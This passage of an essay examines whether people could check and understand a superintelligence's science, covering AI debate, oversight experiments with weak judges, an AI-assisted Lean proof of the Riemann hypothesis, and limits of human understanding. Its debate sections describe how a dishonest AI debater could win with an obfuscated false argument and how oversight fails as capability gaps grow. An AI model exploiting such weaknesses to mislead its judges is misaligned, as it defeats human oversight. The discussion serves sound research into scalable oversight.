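B may also know that A's conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. The usual example involves prime numbers. Suppose A claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and 89, so A splits these numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. B points to the range from 80 to 89, and the judge tries the ten numbers in it and finds that 83 divides 8,051 exactly.

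Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. B therefore knows that one of A's ranges contains a divisor, but has no practical way to find out which. If A offers ten ranges, B has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly and needs similar luck in every later round, so A will almost certainly win with a false claim.

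A doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one in which A has divided the problem so that the answer to one part is wrong, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. The same could happen with a climate projection that depends on thousands of small estimates. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every argument in which B fails to find an error, because B would also fail to find one in a correct argument.

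In the 2025 paper, B estimates the probability that each part of A's argument is correct, instead of having to find the mistake. If A's argument has 100 parts and B can tell that one is wrong but not which, B can give each part a 99 per cent chance of being correct. To win, A has to pick a part and show that B's probability for it was too high or too low. A has no reliable way to do this, because it can't tell which part is wrong either, so a tangled argument no longer gives it an advantage.

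B's probabilities have to be very accurate for this to work, since small errors can add up over a long argument. If the argument has q parts, the proof limits the error on a tangled part to 1/q². With 100 parts, each probability would be off by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the errors would add up to at most one percentage point.

This answers the objection well in theory, but only under certain conditions, which scientific arguments may not meet. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. If each step has a 99.99 per cent chance, that figure rises to 90 per cent. Whether a long argument is likely to be right can therefore depend on differences in the reliability of its steps that nobody knows how to measure for a question about clouds or cells.

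### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers can test debate today by using a weak AI model as the judge and stronger models as the debaters. Two 2024 studies, by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, found that interacting with stronger models can make a judge more accurate. But *The Oversight Game* describes 2024 research in which this kind of oversight worked in some cases and failed when the gap in ability became too large.

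In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the gap in ability between judge and debaters affects oversight. They used 13 language models as judges and debaters. Two debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the judge read the transcript and chose a winner. The questions came from four collections, with 20 from each. If a question was about an article, the judge could not see the article, which imitates a person who has less information than the machines.

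The team compared the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated 400 points below another should win about one comparison in 11.

On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges with higher general ratings did better, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer. This makes sense, because a more capable liar also faced a more capable opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on the fourth, neither the judge's general ability nor the debaters' made much difference. Engels and colleagues found these results promising because they suggest that a good judge might remain effective even when the debaters are extremely persuasive.

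They then estimated what would happen with a larger gap if people could bridge it in steps, with a trusted model judging a slightly stronger one, which would then judge a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72 per cent of the time would both work only about 52 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate for debate at a gap of 400 points was 51.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tossed a coin. The success rate generally fell as the gap grew, and for debate it levelled off near 50 per cent.

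The 51.7 per cent is an extrapolation to a gap of 400 rating points, while the strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart (1377 and 1103). The questions were also few, and a judge who guessed at random on 20 of them would usually get between 6 and 14 right. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might be better at debating, judging or both.

The trends in these experiments suggest that debate fails more often because the judge is weak than because the debaters are strong. If that held with a superintelligence, improving human judges would help more than limiting the machines. But the gap between a person and a superintelligence would presumably be much larger than 400 points. Engels and colleagues also note that their version of debate assumes the two debaters really oppose each other.

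The researchers could calculate a success rate only because they already knew the right answers. For a new claim about rainfall in 2060, nobody could tell whether the judge had ruled correctly. TASTE found that today's models do poorly even at choosing between research proposals. People could mix in questions they had already settled by experiment and see how often the judge got those right. This check would work best for claims that resemble ones people have tested, and a superintelligence's most original claims would be the least likely to resemble them.

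## Can a superintelligence's results be explained to people?

A program can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone see why the theorem is true. Terence Tao divides mathematical work into generating a possible proof, verifying it, and digesting it. To digest a proof, mathematicians simplify it, connect it with what they already know, and find out what else they can use its ideas for.

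A mathematician who found a proof by hand had normally digested much of it along the way. With AI, mathematicians can have a verified proof before they have digested it. Alpöge and Claude generated their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, and computers verified it within a day, but mathematicians are still digesting it.

### The Riemann proof after its release

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files with about 17.4 million lines. Someone reading one line a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 139 years to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof the same day in just under 28 minutes.

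The Lean specialists who confirmed the proof the next day explained why in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Nobody had read the proof in full. Many reports mentioned an English version of more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November Alpöge said this was a joke. He found large numbers extremely funny, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and thought the absurdly pedantic wording of the main theorem would make the joke obvious, but MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) was still reporting the figure as fact in December. Alpöge also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might be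 unnecessary.

Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two shorter versions. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The compact edition has about 76,000, which is 99.6 per cent fewer than the original, and proves the same five theorems. Reading it at a line a minute, 40 hours a week, would take about 32 weeks. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six versions of the kernel accepted the compact edition.

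Techno-Science (2026) suggests that so much of a machine's first proof could be cut because an AI may explore many approaches without looking for the shortest one, and because researchers can use Lean to check that their cuts have not broken the proof. The length of the first proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard its ideas are.

### What mathematicians have explained so far

The overall plan of the proof is fairly simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes it roughly as follows:

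1. Take a weighted count of the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. Certain combinations of these counts never rise much above √x over long stretches of the number line, such as from a million to a billion, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone cares to look.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the combination above this ceiling somewhere in those stretches. So there are no zeros to the right.
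3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left either, and they all lie on the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper bound. The proof uses the chains of theta lifts whose length Claude suggested, along with several other areas of advanced number theory.

On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. She looks at a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on) and proves that if its average there stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis is true. The note makes this easier part of the argument clear but omits the hardest part, the proof that the average does stay below the ceiling. As MeteoWeb explains, Holtz acknowledges the omission at the start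 and leaves that part to the Lean proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone further into the hard part, explaining the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz. One of its central ideas is a tension between how divisible certain mathematical objects are and how large they can be. The same tension exists in ordinary numbers. A positive whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024, so a limit on its size also limits how many times 2 can divide it. Rubinstein's longer guide, a 265-page draft, reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not prove any of them outright.

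In Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević tried to translate the whole proof. He told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that at least ten accounts of the main ideas appeared within a day of the announcement, but they covered only the top 15 to 20 per cent of the argument. He called the rest a deep "logical hole" that his team had to work through layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on this for four days, and mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to stop them getting lost. The team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps, although the code had not mentioned either of them.

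| Version | Length | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | An explanation, and 139 years |
| Readable Lean edition | About 300,000 lines | An explanation in ordinary language |
| Compact Lean edition | About 76,000 lines | The same |
| rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | The same |
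| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | A proof of the ceiling |

AI helped with every version in the table, including Holtz's, for which she used ChatGPT. This gives some hope that a superintelligence could explain its own work, since AI and its users took only days to turn an unreadable proof into something a mathematician could at least start reading. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human fully understood the proof yet, and found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

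Proofs by people can also take a long time to understand. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. They also have to verify it, because it has no Lean version to settle whether it is correct.

### Why a shorter proof can still be hard to understand

The compact edition is less than half a per cent as long as the original, but it isn't proportionally easier to understand. An author can shorten a Lean proof by having an automatic program fill in a step, but this hides why the step works. Sernau's team made their readable edition about four times longer than the compact one.

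Reading time also depends on what the reader already knows. Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician could now read and check the entire proof, but that it would probably take several years. If a 1,000-page version took three working years, each page would take about six hours. The reader would presumably spend most of those hours learning the mathematics behind the page, so cutting pages would not save all of that time.

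A reader can follow every step of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9). One can prove this by checking that it holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². This proof is short and completely convincing, but it makes the result look like a coincidence. Arranging tiles in a square shows the reason. To enlarge an n by n square to the next size, one adds n tiles along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1. Anyone who has seen this can also work out how many small blocks it takes to enlarge a cube to the next size, by counting three flat layers, three rods and one corner block.

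For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians want something like the picture of the tiles. They already believed the hypothesis was true, so the proof's existence told them little new about prime numbers. Tao told Patel in March that people value such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Slijepčević believes there is a simpler and more elegant proof, perhaps using an idea buried in this one, and his team is looking for it.

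In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) argues that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs. Digesting them could then become the slowest stage, unless AI speeds that up just as much.

### A counterexample that fits on a page

Short results can be hard to digest too. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which move every point according to polynomial formulas. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

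In July 2026 a counterexample found with Fable, an Anthropic model, showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. A student can check the counterexample by calculating that determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse.

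One complaint was that mathematicians learned little from the counterexample. It showed that the conjecture was false, but they could not tell from a list of coefficients what had gone wrong, whether there were other counterexamples, or which weaker version of the conjecture might be true. The counterexample was in this respect the opposite of the Riemann proof, since anyone could read the whole counterexample in minutes and still learn little from it.

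In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao tried to supply some of what was missing. He noted that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients in total, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ combinations to try. Since the example is unlikely to have been found by luck, it probably has some structure that people can find and use.

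### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, not from human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used but people did not, and to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, they compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction that reliably separated the two.

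Many of these directions were useless for teaching, so the team kept only concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in games between people did. To test whether it was teachable, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. The concept passed if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions.

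Each grandmaster first solved some puzzles alone, then studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles without help. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four grandmasters did better in the last round than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each round had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle and the largest was five. The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from learning to expect strange moves. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

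The teachability filter limits what the study can show about a superintelligence. Most of the concepts failed it, so the grandmasters never saw them. The study is therefore evidence that people can learn some of a stronger player's ideas when someone has picked out the easiest ones, but not that they could learn the rest.

### Go players got better

There is much more data on the board game Go. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 for *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a modern Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose significantly after programs overtook people in 2016. Players also made more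 moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than earlier new moves.

One example from Go is an early invasion at the 3-3 point, close to the corner of the board. Teachers used to warn students that it gave the opponent too much influence over the centre. Professionals began to play it after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo did in 2017, and it is now ordinary.

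Henrik Karlsson reports in *After AI Beat Them, Professional Go Players Got Better and More Creative* (2023) that only about 40 per cent of the players' improvement came from moves they could have learned by memorising the machine's openings. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice, which suggests that players had learned something more general.

The study could not compare these players with similar professionals who had no access to AI, so other changes in training may have helped. It also used a Go program to judge players who had been studying Go programs, though the program's judgement is probably the best available. The evidence is still stronger than the chess study's, because the players had to put what they had learned to use in real games against opponents trying to win.

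Go programs did not explain their moves in words, so players worked out the reasons by trying variations and watching how the program's estimate of who would win changed. A scientist could question a superintelligence in much the same way if the answers came as quickly. A Go program evaluates a variation in seconds, but a biologist who asks "what if we blocked this gene instead?" can check the answer only with an experiment.

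### The legibility worry

Legibility is how well human scientists can follow and use a result. A result with low legibility can still be useful, as are some drugs that nobody fully understands. But if doctors don't know why a drug works, it is harder for them to predict who should not take it, and harder for chemists to apply the idea to another disease.

The problem could get worse as machines build on their own results. Suppose a superintelligence proves a theorem with a method that nobody understands, then uses that method to prove 50 more. People must understand the method before they can understand any of the 50 proofs. Until they do, they will have more to learn each time the machine builds on its earlier work. They might end up like the human scientists in Chiang's story, who spend their careers deciphering papers by minds that are already working on something newer.

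The Riemann proof is mixed evidence for this worry. At first, even Alpöge could not follow all of it. But when people asked AI to shorten it, AI cut its length by more than 99 per cent in five days. People could ask for this with every result, but they might not bother if understanding a result took much more effort than using it. A company racing to sell a new drug, for example, would have little reason to wait for an explanation.

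### Illusions of understanding

Even a clear explanation may not give people understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do. Scientists may also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are limited to those that suit AI tools. Or they may think a tool is objective when it reflects its builders' choices and the data they used.

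People overestimate how well they understand even everyday devices, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) reports experiments in which people rated their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to write out step by step how they worked. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower, because they had mistaken familiarity with the devices for knowledge of how they work.

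Knowing that other people understand something can create a similar illusion. For *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Rabb told participants about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows. Participants who read that scientists had explained the rock rated their own understanding higher than those who read that scientists had not, although they never saw the explanation. People who work with a superintelligence that can explain everything might easily make the same mistake.

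An explanation can be satisfying but wrong, as Kepler's nested solids were, or right but incomplete. Someone who reads Holtz's six pages might feel that the Riemann hypothesis now makes sense without having learned anything about why the ceiling holds. Holtz is careful to say what she left out, but a machine trained to give satisfying explanations might not be. Lean checks only proofs, so it could not catch an omission in an explanation.

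### Testing whether people understand

Having people predict new cases without the superintelligence's help tests their understanding better than asking them whether they understand. Suppose a superintelligence explains its theory of ageing to a group of biologists, who then have to predict which drug in each of 20 new pairs will keep mice alive longer. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. A second group of biologists, who have not heard the explanation, should predict the results for the same pairs. If the first group does no better than the second, the explanation has failed.

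People's understanding of a superintelligence's results should be tested without its help, because people can do well with a machine's help and learn nothing. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without it, but scored 17 per cent worse than them on a later exam without AI. The harm largely disappeared for another group, whose chatbot gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. So how much people learned from a superintelligence's explanations might depend on whether it made them do some of the work.

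People have already passed a test of this kind in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found a way to win by slowly surrounding a group of stones, which KataGo failed to defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He could not have beaten it with ordinary play, and the program did not repeat the games he had studied.

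Mathematicians could test whether they understand the Riemann proof by trying to extend its method to a related function themselves. Root.cz reports that on 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of some other number systems. The new Lean proof compiles, but it assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and people still have to check that the code states those theorems correctly. A formal extension like this shows that the method works in more cases, but it would show that people understand the method only if they could work out how to adapt it without an AI.

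Such tests would show degrees of understanding. A mathematician might be able to adapt the second and third steps of the Riemann proof but not understand the first. A biologist might make good predictions about drugs like those in the explanation and bad ones about anything else. Someone using a rule of thumb could also pass if the new cases are too similar to the old ones, so the examiner should choose cases where a shallow rule and the real reason give different answers. Choosing them may require someone who already understands the theory, and at first that might be only the superintelligence. People could ask it to propose the hard cases, as long as they used experiments or Lean to check the answers. If people kept failing, they would not know whether they needed a better explanation or whether the result had no explanation short enough for a person to learn.

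## Could science find things no human could ever understand?

Biologists who kept failing to understand a superintelligence's theory might just need more time or a better explanation, or the theory might be permanently beyond them, as prime numbers are beyond rats. Some philosophers think such theories exist, because evolution gave the human brain limits. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, and thinks people can understand anything that any other mind can.

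### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that we should expect limits on what any animal can understand. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much people train them, because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls a question a problem if people could answer it, and a mystery if they never could. Mysteries are relative to a species, so a differently built intelligence might find human mysteries easy and wonder why people can't see the answers.

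This is a good reason to think there are limits, but it doesn't show where they are. People have no wings but can still fly, and Chomsky notes that they sometimes use instruments to match the navigation of ants and bees. He recommends pushing against the limits while trying to discover them by experiment (Chomsky, 2020).

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Through introspection, people can observe their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and when they examine a brain, they find cells and signals but no experiences. He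 is sure that consciousness has a natural explanation, but people might be no more able to understand it than five-year-olds are to understand relativity.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses finding a true theory with making intuitive sense of it. In quantum mechanics, for example, it may be impossible to grasp how a particle can be in two places at once, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe what particles do. McGinn's arguments show at most that the true theory of consciousness would feel baffling, which would not stop scientists from finding it.

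If a superintelligence found the theory, however, people might have it and still not understand it. The Conversation's *Human intelligence have we reached the limit of knowledge* cites the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives "42" as the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. Nobody in the story knows what this means. Vlerick and Boudry make a good case that human limits need not stop science, but their argument allows for a great deal of science that no human understands.

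Ideas that baffle scientists can also become familiar over time. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, even though his theory of gravity seemed to require it. Later physicists got used to the idea. Chomsky doesn't count this as progress in understanding the world. He thinks scientists lowered their aim: they stopped trying to make sense of the world itself and settled for theories they could understand.

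David Wolpert (2022) has a more general worry about the tools people think with. He argues that language extends what people can think but still leaves their abilities very limited. Mathematics may be deeply limited too, because people ultimately express it in language. If he is right, the success of mathematics in physics is weaker evidence of what people can understand than it seems. People would notice the parts of nature that their mathematics describes well, and might have no idea that they were missing anything. The worry is as hard to support as it is to refute, because nobody could give an example of something inconceivable. Wolpert offers only a "partial, sort-of, sideways answer" to the question of what people can learn about such things.

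### Deutsch's universal explainers

Some people worry that a superintelligence could be to humans as humans are to insects. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, calls this a fallacy. His argument has four steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other, and the human brain is such a computer.
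3. What a human can think therefore differs from what a machine can think only because of speed and memory.
4. Technology can supply people with more of both.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond the human brain, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. Pencil and paper already supply some memory. If people lack anything else, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

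Rees might answer that another species could have a special brain part for concepts that people lack. Deutsch said in Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that such a part could only be another computer, so engineers could build a device that produced the same signals and connect it to a human brain.

The comparison with the supernatural is less convincing, because dogs can't understand electrons and that doesn't make electrons supernatural. Deutsch would say that people, unlike dogs, explain things, and he told Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than the human one. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But natural selection also produced the brains that worked out the theory of black holes, so their origin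 doesn't settle the matter either.

Chomsky replied to Deutsch that something can be infinite and still have limits. For example, English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. However, an English speaker can learn Greek, so the example supports Deutsch's view about as well as it supports Chomsky's.

Patel asked how people could be universal explainers when so many struggle with simple tasks. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that this was far too large a group to have faulty hardware. He attributed the difference to their software, meaning the ideas and interests they had acquired, which they could in principle change. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test because he could blame software for almost any failure to learn. Even if people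 can change their software, a scientist could need more years to acquire the right ideas than they have left to work.

### Following a program by hand

Even if Deutsch is right about computation, he still has to show that being able to carry out a computation means being able to understand it. A child can learn to test whether a number is divisible by 11 by alternately adding and subtracting its digits. For 2,728, the sum is 2 − 7 + 2 − 8 = −11, which is a multiple of 11, so 2,728 is too. The child can follow this rule without knowing why it works. Someone who understands it knows that 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are alternately one more and one less than a multiple of 11. That person could also work out a rule for 101, which is to alternately add and subtract pairs of digits.

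A patient enough person could run an AI by hand, the way the child tests numbers. A simple neural network with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications to produce one answer. A person who spent ten seconds on each and worked day and night would need about 317 years. They would then have the machine's answer, but would understand it no better than if the machine had printed it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, when he imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules.

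Krenn and Champion describe an AI system that found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors, all of them more sensitive in theory than existing designs. The researchers could calculate how the designs would perform, by hand or with software, but after half a year of analysis they still could not understand why the designs worked. Six months is not long enough to show that no human ever will.

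One commenter in the online discussion defends Deutsch, saying he never claimed that universal computation was enough. On this reading, Deutsch thinks people understand the world by guessing explanations and criticising them, which nobody does by following rules by rote. The reading is fair, but it weakens Deutsch's case, because mathematicians have proved that some computers are universal and nobody has proved anything comparable about explainers. Deutsch writes that other levels of universality are conceivable, and only tentatively assumes that there are none.

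Another commenter suggests that a person who slowly added hardware to their brain might come to understand anything, but could not necessarily explain it to their present self. The commenter compares this to teaching a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to carry out every operation but would have no idea what the operations were for. On this view, Deutsch's conclusion could be true only of heavily augmented scientists.

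### Limits in principle and in practice

Some limits apply to machines as well as people. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves that for any two physical computers, including quantum computers, there are yes-or-no questions about the universe that nobody can even pose to at least one of them. A superintelligence would be a physical computer, so results like these give no reason to think it could understand things people couldn't.

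The practical limits do differ. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that humans have limited time, computation and communication. Suppose the shortest good explanation of ageing had a million pages. A biologist who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would get through 200,000 in a 40-year career. Five biologists could each read a fifth of it, but they would then have to explain to one another how the parts fit together. Because people exchange ideas slowly, the five might understand every page between them without any of them understanding ageing.

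A practical limit can also become permanent. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that make problem-solving possible. If they take too long, they may never solve it.

*The end of inquiry?* asks whether science would end abruptly, like hitting a brick wall, or gradually, like getting bogged down in a swamp. *The end of science?* (2020) challenges those who believe in permanent mysteries to show that no combination of mind-extending tools could bring people any closer to a solution. This is a fair challenge to McGinn, who believes in something like the wall. But if science gets bogged down instead, tools that could eventually get people through are little help to a scientist who needs an answer within one career.

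### Patterns with no short description

An explanation might have a million pages because nobody has found a shorter version, or because there isn't one. Mathematicians call a list of digits incompressible if no computer program shorter than the list can print it. A thousand digits that go 010101 and so on are easy to compress, since a program can print "01" 500 times. A list of a thousand coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. If the programs are also written in 0s and 1s, fewer than one list in 500 has a program ten or more digits shorter than the list.

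A scientific theory is partly a short description of a lot of data. Newton's laws fit on a page and can replace huge tables of planetary positions. If some data had no shorter description, even a superintelligence would find no pattern in them. People would struggle with data that can be compressed only partly. A machine might reduce a billion pages of measurements from living cells to a million-page theory and be unable to shorten it further. The theory would describe a real pattern but be too long for any person to learn.

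Nobody knows how common such patterns are in nature, and it may be impossible to prove that a particular theory can't be shortened. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that, for any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, there is some length L such that the axioms can't prove, for any specific string of digits, that the shortest program that prints it is longer than L. A superintelligence might therefore fail to find a shorter version of its theory and also be unable to prove that none exists.

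People can often predict how something will behave without a full description of it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could write down where they all are. But pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict roughly what happens to the air in a bicycle pump. A million-page theory of the cell might also have a ten-page approximation that is good enough for most purposes, unless small details make a large difference to how cells behave.

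### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that some theorems have enormously long proofs in one formal system but short ones in a stronger system. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols," where S is a consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic. Gödel had found a way to turn such sentences into statements about numbers.

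If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and S could show this by checking the proof. S would then prove both the sentence and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do. So the sentence is true. S can prove it by going through every text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof. But every proof of it in S needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who adds the assumption that S is consistent can prove the sentence in a paragraph.

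The length of a proof therefore depends on which axioms it may use, and a long proof doesn't show that a theorem is permanently beyond people. Even without new axioms, a first proof may be much longer than necessary, as the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. If a superintelligence used a new axiom to give a short proof, people would still need a reason to believe the axiom, because Lean could confirm only that the theorem followed from it.

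No single system would give short proofs of everything, either. No formula can calculate a maximum length for a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given statement had a proof by checking every text up to that length, but Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no computer can decide this for every statement.

Gödel's sentence is artificial, but some natural questions have also been settled by extremely long proofs. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to study whether the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and nobody knows whether there is a short one.

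These results are about proofs, but scientists accept a theory because of evidence, not because they derived it from axioms. Gödel's work does not imply that the laws of physics are complicated. It is more relevant to the consequences of those laws, which can be very hard to work out even when the theory is short. Krenn and Champion give the example of superconductivity, which nobody can see directly in Schrödinger's equation. Physicists discovered it in 1911 but had no good explanation until 1957.

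### Results that nobody could survey

Scientists accepted results that nobody could follow in full long before current AI. One such result is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) reports that Augustus De Morgan heard of the question in 1852.

Appel and Haken began by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered one with the fewest possible countries. They drew up a list of arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that none of them could occur in it, so no map needs five colours. The list had more than a thousand arrangements, and Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

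In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Traditionally, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning read it through and see that it was right. This proof had a gap that was filled by the result of a computer experiment. Other critics complained that it lacked structure and elegance, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Mathematicians published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier described a version for a proof assistant in 2008. This made an error much less likely, but it did not fully answer Tymoczko, because people still had to trust that a computer had run correctly.

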